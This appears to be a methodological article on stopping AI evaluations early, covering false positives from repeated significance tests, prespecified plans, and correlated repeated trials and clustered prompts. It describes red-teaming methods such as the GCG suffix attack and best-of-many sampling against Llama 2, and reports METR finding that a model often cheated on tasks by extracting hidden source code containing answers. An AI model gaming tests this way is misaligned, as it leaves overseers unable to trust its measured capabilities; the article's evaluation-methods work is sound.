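# Stopping AI evaluations early without inflating false positives

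## Why checking results early produces false positives

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do, or what people can get it to do, by scoring its answers to a set of prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or the text of attacks. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run many trials. A trial is one run of a model on one prompt and yields one score. Another trial of the same model on the same prompt is called a repetition. Red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, also uses many trials. Its usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that produce the unwanted behaviour when attacks are sampled by a stated method.

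Trials take time and money, and the outcome often looks settled well before the last one. Early stopping means ending the evaluation at that point, and there are sound ways to do it. But the most natural way is probably to run an ordinary significance test every so often and stop as soon as the result is significant. Evaluators who do this will report differences that don't exist, possibly several times as often as the test's stated error rate suggests.

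Checking results early has become more tempting as evaluations have become more expensive. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), according to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and quick release cycles leave less time to run them. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, attribute the expense to high-resolution images, long contexts and the use of other language models as judges. Human graders are also expensive, which is the starting point of *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026).

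Much of this spending adds little to the results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, cites evidence from several popular benchmarks that fewer than a fifth of the test items can give nearly the same results as the full set. Stopping early can save even more when the question is easy. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), deciding which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, took 6.2% of the full evaluation. But most of those models were far from the top, and deciding among only the twenty highest-scoring models took 31%.

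### Two equally good models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B is better at some kind of task, and doesn't know that both solve exactly 60% of such tasks. The evaluator plans to give each model up to 1,000 freshly drawn prompts in ten batches of 100, with one trial per prompt.

An evaluator uses a significance test to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, which here is that the two models have equal success rates. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, conventionally 0.05.

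Since A and B are equally good in this example, any rejection is a false positive, or type I error. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis at any point in the evaluation, and alpha is the highest false positive rate that the evaluator will accept. A threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive rate of 5% when the evaluator runs one test at a sample size fixed beforehand, but running several tests at that threshold raises the rate above 5%.

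Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated real effect exists. *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013) describes it as "the chance of detecting a real difference if it is present". If B's true success rate had been 66%, a single test on all 1,000 prompts per model would have detected the difference about 80% of the time, while a single test on the first 100 would have detected it about 14% of the time. So there is good reason to continue when an early look finds no significant difference.

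An evaluator who checks early tests for a difference after each batch, stops at the first p-value below 0.05 and declares a winner. To reach that threshold, the gap between A and B must be about 14 percentage points after the first batch, 6 after five batches and a little over 4 after ten. If no test gives a p-value below 0.05, the evaluator reports "no difference found" after 1,000 prompts. When A and B have identical success rates, this procedure declares a winner about 19% of the time.

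Checking results repeatedly and acting on them invalidates the p-value, according to Arviv and colleagues. An evaluator who watched every interim p-value but always ran all 1,000 prompts, and reported only the last test, would still have a false positive rate of 5%. B might get lucky in the third batch and the p-value might dip to 0.03, but by the tenth batch the effect of that luck would usually have faded. An evaluator who stops at the dip reports the lucky result as final. One who sees an unremarkable p-value keeps going and gets another chance at a low one, so stopping early adds false positives without removing any.

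### How fast the error grows

Suppose 1,000 evaluations of this kind all compare equally good models, with two equally spaced looks at the results. At the first look, about 50 cross the threshold by chance and stop. If all 1,000 had continued, about 50 would also be over the threshold at the second look, but roughly 20 of those would have already crossed at the first. The other 30 or so are new, so about 80 evaluations produce a false positive in total, a rate of 8%.

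Successive tests overlap because each reuses the data from earlier ones. *Early Stopping*, a textbook chapter on sequential experiments, gives the exact correlation between the test statistics at looks j and k (with j the earlier) as √(j/k) when batches are the same size. The correlation is 0.71 between the first and second looks and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth. A tenth look therefore adds much less false-positive risk than a second, but it still adds some, because with a correlation below 1, a result that was under the threshold can cross it.

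| Looks | False positive rate with accumulating data | Rate if every look used only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column is 1 − 0.95^k, where k is the number of looks. The middle column is from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. It assumes equally spaced looks, a normally distributed outcome with known variance, and a two-sided 5% test, which counts a gap in either direction. Pocock adds that other kinds of outcome and other patterns of looks give broadly similar results.

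*Sequential Analysis*, another textbook chapter, credits the calculations to a 1969 paper by the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues, which gave false positive rates of 14.2% for 5 looks at the data, 37.4% for 100 and 53.0% for 1,000. One of those colleagues, Klim McPherson, brought the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. His table showed ten looks raising a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

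A simulation cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* also produced a similar error rate, 14.3%, with a first look at 10 observations and four more looks, each after another 10. In Pocock's table, the 19% figure is for ten looks, though some readers may see it given for five, as in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials.

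With no limit on the number of looks, the false positive rate tends to 100%. Robbins (1952) explained why in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. If scores have mean zero and variance one under the null hypothesis, and S(n) is the sum of the first n, the usual one-sided test rejects when S(n) exceeds a√n, where the constant a sets the test's strictness. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of S(n) grow like √(2n log log n), which eventually outgrows a√n for any fixed a. Someone who can keep sampling forever is therefore certain to reject a true null hypothesis, even with a = 3.09, where a single test would do so only once in a thousand times.

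"Eventually" can mean a very long time here. The function log log n grows so slowly that, for a threshold of 3.09, the swings overtake the line at about 10^51 observations, though a crossing can happen by chance much sooner. No evaluation budget is that large, so the finite rows of the table matter more in practice than the limit, and the false positive rates in those rows are already too high.

Robbins told the story with an unscrupulous experimenter and an unwary statistician, then remarked that the two are "often the same person". Researchers can do this without bad faith. In a survey of cancer trials reported by Pocock, 33 of the 40 investigators who replied had analysed their results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. AI evaluation may well be in a similar position. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on auditing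 models that read financial charts, describes evaluation runs as "routinely stopped early" because of budget limits, providers withdrawing a model, or interim results.

Extra looks at the results also raise the chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that really is false, according to the paper on questionable research practices, so an evaluator who peeks finds more true differences along with the spurious ones. But the evaluator could get more power openly, by running more trials or announcing a higher alpha. An evaluator who peeks without correcting for it reports a false positive rate of 5% when the procedure's rate was 14% or 19%, and readers can't tell what the actual rate was.

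### What counts as a stopping rule

A stopping rule determines, from past data alone, whether to run another trial. "Stop after 1,000 prompts" is a stopping rule, and so is "stop at the first p-value below 0.05". *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), which develops a test for medical trials that tolerates unplanned stops, also allows rules that the analyst does not know or that outside events impose, such as running out of money. It excludes decisions that depend on future data. An evaluator who runs all ten batches and then reports the result as of batch six, where the gap was widest, has not followed a stopping rule, because choosing batch six required knowing the results of batches seven to ten.

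Every evaluation stops according to some rule, written down or not. If the money runs out for reasons unrelated to the scores, a single ordinary significance test at that point is still valid. In practice, it can be hard to establish that the scores didn't affect the decision to stop. If the team would have asked for more budget had the p-value been 0.06 instead of 0.04, the actual stopping rule depended on the data, and the ordinary test no longer has its stated error rate.

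### Independence and exchangeability

The figures in the table also assume that the scores are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Flips of a coin known to be fair are independent, for example, because the chance of heads on the sixth flip is still one half after five heads.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. Observations are exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it repeatedly. The first flip has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises to 82%, so the flips are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads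 each have a probability of 9%, and the same symmetry holds for longer sequences.

Independent flips with a constant chance of heads are always exchangeable, but exchangeable results are not always independent, as the bag example shows, so exchangeability is the weaker condition. Independence without a constant chance does not guarantee exchangeability. If someone bends the coin a little further after every flip, the flips can stay independent, but heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads no longer have the same probability.

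The same numbers can describe a model that passes 90% of the time on half the prompts in a bank (the easy ones) and 10% of the time on the other half. Suppose an evaluator draws one prompt at random and runs it ten times. A pass on the first run makes it more likely that the prompt is easy and that later runs will pass too, so the ten scores are exchangeable but not independent. If the evaluator uses a formula for ten independent trials, it will overstate the evidence even with a single test at the end, and checking results early will make the overstatement worse.

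Exchangeability also fails when early batches have a different distribution from late ones. This can happen because a benchmark file lists its easy items first or because the model is updated halfway through a run. Shuffling the prompts fixes only the first problem. AISI makes random task order the main practical requirement of its early-stopping tool, so that early estimates don't depend on which tasks came first. Labels can be exchangeable too. If A and B behave identically, swapping their names on the answers to a prompt doesn't change any probabilities, and permutation tests rely on this.

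### Three ways to stop early and keep the error rate

Evaluators can restore validity in three ways. They can plan a fixed number of looks and apply a stricter threshold at each, so that the overall false positive rate stays at alpha. They can replace the p-value with an e-process, a running evidence score whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. This lets them check after every trial and stop at a point they hadn't planned. Or they can base the decision to stop on something other than the effect, usually the precision of the estimate. AISI's tool optstop, for example, stops when the uncertainty around a score is narrow enough. Stopping on precision removes most of the incentive to wait for a lucky result, but the decision can still depend partly on the results, because the width of the interval for a pass-or-fail score depends on the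 estimated success rate.

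## What to fix before the first trial

Each of these methods limits the false positive rate for one particular claim, which the evaluator has to choose. The results can influence any choice the evaluator hasn't made before the trials begin, and no stopping threshold corrects for that. So the evaluator needs a plan before the first trial, and most of the plan will cover decisions other than when to stop.

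### The quantity to be estimated

The estimand is the quantity that an observed success rate estimates. In a capability evaluation, it might be the probability that the model solves a task drawn at random from a given bank in a single run, with stated tools and a stated token limit. Counting a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds would change the estimand and usually raise its value.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates put unlike quantities side by side. They discuss a study of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival called GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. GCG's rate was based on one response per request, while the study's own attack generated 392 responses per request, from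 which a scoring program picked the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the gap may reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far extra tries alone can go. They sent each of 160 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using no attack and a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% with about as many tries, but those results came from a different judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded).

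The choice of requests matters too. Another research team wrote those 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one request only asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. A model that answers a borderline or permitted request isn't necessarily unsafe.

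An evaluator can avoid most of this by writing down what counts as a success, which requests an attacker might make and how often, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of tries. Red-teamers who only want to find an example of a failure, not report a rate, can skip this step.

### Three questions and their null hypotheses

The null hypothesis is a statement about the estimand, and which one you choose determines which mistake alpha limits. Let p_A and p_B be the success rates of two models. For a single model, let p be the success rate on tasks that measure a capability, and c the threshold for that capability. Let q be the model's attack success rate, and L the limit that q must stay below.

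| Question | Null hypothesis | Claim if the test rejects it | Result of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is model B better than model A? | p_B − p_A ≤ 0 | B is better | A team switches to a model that is no better |
| Does the capability exceed the threshold? | p ≤ c | The capability exceeds c | False alarm: needless safeguards or delay |
| Is the attack success rate below the limit? | q ≥ L | The rate is below L | False assurance: release of a model that is too easy to attack |

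In the second row, the more dangerous mistake is usually missing a capability that the model has. Power, rather than alpha, limits that mistake. In the third row, the dangerous mistake is a false positive.

Failing to reject p ≤ c does not show that the capability is below the threshold, because an evaluation with too few trials rarely rejects any null hypothesis. Showing that requires rejecting the opposite null hypothesis, p ≥ c, which has the same form as the third row. Readers should also check which hypothesis a paper uses as the null. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses H₀ for acceptable risk and H₁ for elevated risk, the reverse of the third row.

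### The smallest difference that matters

With enough prompts, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. For example, Arviv and colleagues note that a gain of 0.1 points may not justify replacing a model in production, even if it is statistically significant. The evaluator should therefore set the smallest gain that would change the decision.

The smallest difference the evaluation should detect largely determines how many prompts it needs, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the number. In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts per model gave 80% power to detect a rise from 60% to 66%. Detecting a rise to 63% with the same power takes about 4,100 prompts per model, and a rise to 61% takes about 37,500.

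If the smallest difference worth detecting is used only to set the sample size, a significant result supports only the claim that B is better than A, possibly by very little. To claim that B is better by more than two points, the evaluator has to test the null hypothesis p_B − p_A ≤ 0.02, which takes more data.

A claim that two models are equally good also needs a margin. The null hypothesis is that they differ by at least that margin in either direction, and the evaluator rejects it only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. An observed difference near zero isn't enough, since a small sample can easily produce one by luck.

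### Alpha and power

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* gives 2.5% as the conventional alpha for a one-sided test in drug trials. The agency's June 2026 draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness allows some flexibility around that number, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*. AI evaluators have even less reason to copy it without considering the consequences of each kind of error.

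Suppose a capability becomes worrying when a model solves more than 20% of certain tasks, and the evaluator especially wants to catch a model that solves 30%. The budget allows 120 independent trials and a single test at the end. If the evaluator raises the alarm at 32 or more successes, a model at exactly 20% will trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time, and the test will miss a model at 30% about 19% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 28 successes raises the false alarm rate to about 21% and reduces the miss rate to about 4%.

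The second cutoff is probably the better choice if a false alarm leads to a fortnight of extra testing and a miss puts a dangerous model on the market. The first looks more rigorous because its alpha is the familiar 5%.

When the claim is that attacks rarely succeed, alpha should be small, which requires more trials. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response and being wrongly certified. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes 459 prompts.

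### The maximum budget

The null hypothesis, the smallest difference to detect, alpha, power and how much the scores vary together determine the number of trials. If the team can't run that many, it has to raise the smallest difference it aims to detect, lower the power or raise alpha, and it should do so before seeing any scores.

The budget should also cover the design's maximum number of trials, because the evaluations that run longest are often the close ones. The FDA notes that a design with interim looks can have a larger maximum than a fixed design, even if it needs fewer trials on average.

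A minimum sample size is useful too. Drug regulators worry that a trial stopped early for a good result will have too little data on side effects. A red-team evaluation that stops after 100 prompts spread evenly over ten kinds of harm has the same problem, because it tests each kind with only ten prompts.

### The scoring rule

The scoring rule is part of the definition of the rate. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline responses, gives the same model a higher harm rate. Changing the judge partway through an evaluation therefore changes the quantity being estimated.

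Keeping the same judge throughout is still not enough if its error rates depend on which system it is judging. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. But it recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The expected measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. In general, if the true success rate is q, the expected measured rate is q times the share of real successes recognised, plus 1 − q times the share of failures wrongly flagged.

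A single test at the 5% level with 200 prompts per system would find a difference between these two equally vulnerable systems about 80% of the time, and more prompts would make that false finding even more likely. None of the early-stopping methods helps, because the judged rates really are different. The evaluator has to check the judge against trusted labels for each system separately, preferably before the run.

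A recent capability evaluation shows how much the treatment of a few awkward trials can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

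| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 48 hours. Under the first rule, the whole interval is below that threshold. Under the second, the interval spans it, and under the third, the estimate is far above it. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could reach almost any conclusion about whether the safeguards were required.

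METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Fixing a rule in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the convenient number, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. Counting cheating as failure makes p ≤ c harder to reject, so it lowers the chance of a false alarm and raises the chance of a miss. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

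METR believes that the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluator should therefore fix the instructions and the scoring rule, and state how to handle crashes, timeouts and refusals.

### Who may see interim results

The FDA strongly recommends that only qualified people who are independent of those running a trial see interim comparisons between treatments. It reasons that knowing the results changes people's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict and impossible to correct for afterwards. Red-teamers who hear that model B is resisting attacks better than model A may put more effort into B, and human graders may read B's answers more generously.

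Red-teamers can't avoid seeing whether their own attacks work. Drug trials have a similar problem when doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment. According to FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), it is still feasible in such trials to withhold the running totals for each treatment. The document is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on standards. In an AI evaluation, a script could compute the running totals and return only "continue" or "stop".

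### What can change after the trials begin

Prespecification has a fairly exact meaning in drug trials. The FDA's 2019 guidance calls a change "prospective" if its details were settled before anyone compared the treatments on the accumulating data, and says the plan should nearly always be in the protocol before the trial starts. The ICH draft's definition requires the plan to be set before the trial starts. The plan should include the number and timing of interim looks, the rule for acting on them and the statistical methods.

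A later change prompted only by outside information doesn't affect the error rate, just as a stop forced by an unrelated budget cut doesn't. However, the FDA considers it very hard to prove that the results played no part in the change unless the people deciding haven't seen them.

Changing the sample size after looking at the models' pooled scores also has little or no effect on the false positive rate in most comparisons. If the plan assumed that A and B would each pass 90% of prompts and together they pass 50%, the variance of the scores is almost three times what was planned, and the evaluator can add prompts to restore the power. This doesn't work for the threshold and limit questions, because with only one model the pooled score is the result.

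Stopping early because success looks unlikely is usually safe too. Under a nonbinding futility rule, the evaluator may stop or continue, because the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis is calculated as if no one stops for futility. Under a binding rule, the threshold is easier to meet because the calculation assumes the evaluator will stop whenever the rule requires it, so an evaluator who ignores the rule loses the guarantee on false positives. The FDA would probably treat a drug trial that ignored a binding rule as having failed to provide evidence, whatever its final result.

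The changes that void the false positive guarantee are those made in response to the comparison's results, unless the test was designed to allow them. Examples include bringing the next look forward because the last result was close to the threshold, and enlarging the evaluation because of the gap seen so far. Enlarging it for that reason can more than double the false positive rate under an ordinary analysis, according to the FDA. There is no general correction for dropping prompts or switching to a different null hypothesis after seeing which side is ahead.

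Evaluators will sometimes discover a real bug in the scorer halfway through. The safest way to fix it is probably to have someone who hasn't seen the results by model decide on the repair, and then to rescore every trial, including those the bug seemed not to affect.

With a test that is valid at any stopping time, the evaluator doesn't have to plan the number or timing of looks at the data, but still has to fix the null hypothesis, alpha and the scoring rule before the first trial.

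## Counting repeated answers to the same prompt

The plan also has to define what counts as one observation. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 prompts ten times each and puts the 500 scores into a test meant for independent trials. Answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, so the 500 scores contain less information than 500 independent ones would, often much less.

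Repeated answers to the same prompt are probably the most common reason evaluation data aren't exchangeable. Suppose the scores are listed in order, ten for the first prompt, then ten for the second, and so on. The tenth score tends to agree with the nine before it and the eleventh doesn't, so swapping those two changes the joint distribution. Whole prompts are still exchangeable if the evaluator drew them at random, so permutation tests on such data shuffle whole prompts.

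### What a repetition adds

Let p_i be the probability that the model passes prompt i, and μ the average of p_i over the population of prompts. The between-prompt variance σ_b² measures how much p_i varies from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance σ_w² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and measures how much single scores vary around their own prompt's pass rate. With n prompts and m repetitions of each, the mean score has variance

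σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

Statisticians have long split the variance of an average score into a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part, and Miller (2024) worked this out for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, while repeating the same prompts shrinks only the within-prompt part.

The correlation between two answers to the same prompt is ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). For pass-or-fail scores, the variance above then equals

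μ(1 − μ)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor before the brackets is the variance that nm independent trials would have. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the threshold c is 50%, and a model passes half the prompts in a population about 85% of the time and the other half about 15% of the time. Its true success rate is exactly 50%, and ρ is 0.5. With 50 prompts and ten repetitions of each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 trials are worth about 91 independent ones. An evaluator who treats the trials as independent calculates a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and rejects the null hypothesis when the observed rate is more than 4.4 points from 50%. Because the real standard error is 5.2 points, this two-sided 5% test will falsely reject about 40% of the time. A one-sided 5% test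 of the null hypothesis p ≤ c will do so about 24% of the time.

| Repetitions of each of 50 prompts | Trials | Equivalent independent trials | False positive rate of a naive two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 67 | 11% |
| 5 | 250 | 83 | 26% |
| 10 | 500 | 91 | 40% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99 | 78% |

However many times the evaluator runs these prompts, the data can't provide more information than n/ρ = 100 independent trials. An evaluator who adds repetitions as a precaution makes a false positive from the naive test more likely. Stricter thresholds for interim looks don't solve this, because they correct only for the number of looks, and the test's standard error is still too small.

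The order of the trials matters if an evaluation might stop early. After 100 trials, running each of the 50 prompts twice gives as much information as 67 independent trials, while running each of the first ten prompts ten times gives only as much as 18.

### How large the correlation is in practice

In practice, ρ can be higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. The correlation between a model's runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. When the intervals accounted for the correlation between runs, 12 of the 15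 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

Other datasets have lower correlations but can still have large design effects. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

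The correlation also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and repetition might have helped more at a higher one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model's pass rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at temperature zero each becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run per question is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero repetition can no longer reduce it.

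Repetition can still be worthwhile if prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of repetitions is √(σ_w²c_p/(σ_b²c_g)), where c_p is the cost of a new prompt and c_g the cost of one run. In the 50-prompt example the two variances are equal, so ten repetitions would be best if writing and checking a prompt cost as much as 100 runs. On the LeetCode problems, five repetitions would be best only if a problem cost about as much as 88 runs. However, an evaluator needs at least two runs on some of the prompts to estimate ρ.

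### A fixed benchmark or a population of prompts

So far the 50 prompts have represented a wider population, but sometimes the evaluator only wants to know how well the model does on those 50. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

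For benchmark accuracy, differences between prompts are not sampling error, because anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same prompts. Only the within-prompt variance remains, and each repetition helps reduce the error because it is an independent draw given the prompt. In the example, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, below the naive 2.2. A naive 5% test of benchmark accuracy would reject a true null hypothesis only about 0.6% of the time, so it rarely gives false positives but has less power than it could. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval that treats all the runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

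Whether to estimate accuracy on the fixed benchmark or on the population depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed benchmark for reporting a score on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, and the population when the problems represent a broader kind of task. A red team usually wants the population, because real attackers will write their own prompts. A developer who checks each new version of a model against the same regression suite may reasonably treat the suite as fixed. The choice can change the result. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

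An evaluation can target a population of prompts without drawing its prompts from that population at random. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems available, and they say that treating these problems as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

To estimate performance on a population of prompts, an evaluator should count each prompt as one observation, scored by the average of its repetitions. Fifty prompts give 50 observations, whether the evaluator runs each prompt once or a hundred times. At an interim look, the sample size is the number of finished prompts.

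For a fixed benchmark, it is safest to count one complete pass through all the prompts as a single observation. If the evaluator stops after running 25 of the 50 prompts once each, differences between prompts affect the result again, because the 25 are only a sample of the benchmark. The between-prompt part of the variance is then about half what it would be for 25 prompts drawn from an unlimited population, and it disappears only when the pass is complete.

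*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a fixed benchmark over complete passes in this way. One pass can be misleading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single pass ranked the models differently from 20 passes in 9 cases out of 20, though only among three closely matched models. Analysing units smaller than a pass can save trials, but the units must be independent within the pass, and Gao and colleagues point out that different random seeds don't guarantee this. For example, runs can share a cache, and nobody can detect that from the scores alone.

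The number of successes and the number of trials also have to use the same unit. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and users receive individual responses. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

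### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt gives one observation, the difference between the models' average scores on it. Prompts that are hard for both models then add little noise. For this reason, *Who Gets Named* doesn't apply its design effect to comparisons between models.

The differences can still cluster, because one model may be better at some prompts and worse at others. Gao and colleagues found that two small models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and MiMo-7B-RL, each had clear advantages on particular GSM8K problems, although their overall scores were only 0.8 points apart. If the target is a population of prompts, the evaluator should therefore calculate ρ from the paired differences rather than the raw scores, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does.

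Collecting repeated answers tends to help more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model, because the question difficulty that both models share cancels out. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions and 80% power, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Shared passages, templates and attack families

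Prompts can also resemble each other. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a red team may produce hundreds of attacks by filling in a few templates. A model that misunderstands the passage or is vulnerable to a template will tend to fail on the whole group.

Miller's clustered standard error accounts for correlation between scores in the same cluster. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares. The evaluator then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of scores to get the standard error. The result is close to the ordinary standard error when scores within a cluster are unrelated, because their deviations tend to cancel, and larger when those scores tend to be high or low together. The same calculation works for repeated answers, with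 each prompt as a cluster.

Miller tried it on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H's effective sample size shrank much less, with fewer questions per passage and presumably less correlation between them. An evaluator can't safely guess the correction from the type of benchmark.

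An alternative is a mixed model, which gives each cluster its own random offset but normally uses the same within-cluster correlation throughout. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's formula still targets the right variance when some clusters are more tightly correlated than others, and suggests comparing the two methods as a check.

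Clustering is especially a problem for claims that attacks rarely succeed, because it makes a clean result more likely by luck. Kaur's figure of 299 prompts assumes that the prompts are independent, in which case a model with a 1% harm rate has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, ten each, with a correlation of only 0.1 within a template. If the templates' harm rates follow a beta distribution, the chance of a clean result rises to about 12%. The formula for independent prompts gives 20% when used with the effective sample size of 158, which is consistent with Kaur's warning that this shortcut is only a rough approximation.

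When data are grouped at several levels, the evaluator should cluster by the unit that was randomly sampled. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* gives a passage of text as an example of such a unit. A red team that samples 20 attack families and writes 15 prompts for each has 20 clusters, even if the prompts look very different.

Some choices, such as the judge or the wording of the instructions, affect every trial in the evaluation. The trials then act like one cluster, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the error from those choices. In simulations for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a result that still depended on one judge and one wording. The evaluator has to either vary those choices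 or limit the claim to the ones used.

### Too few clusters at an early look

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable, and early looks at the data have the fewest. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters. It puts the actual false positive rate of a 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

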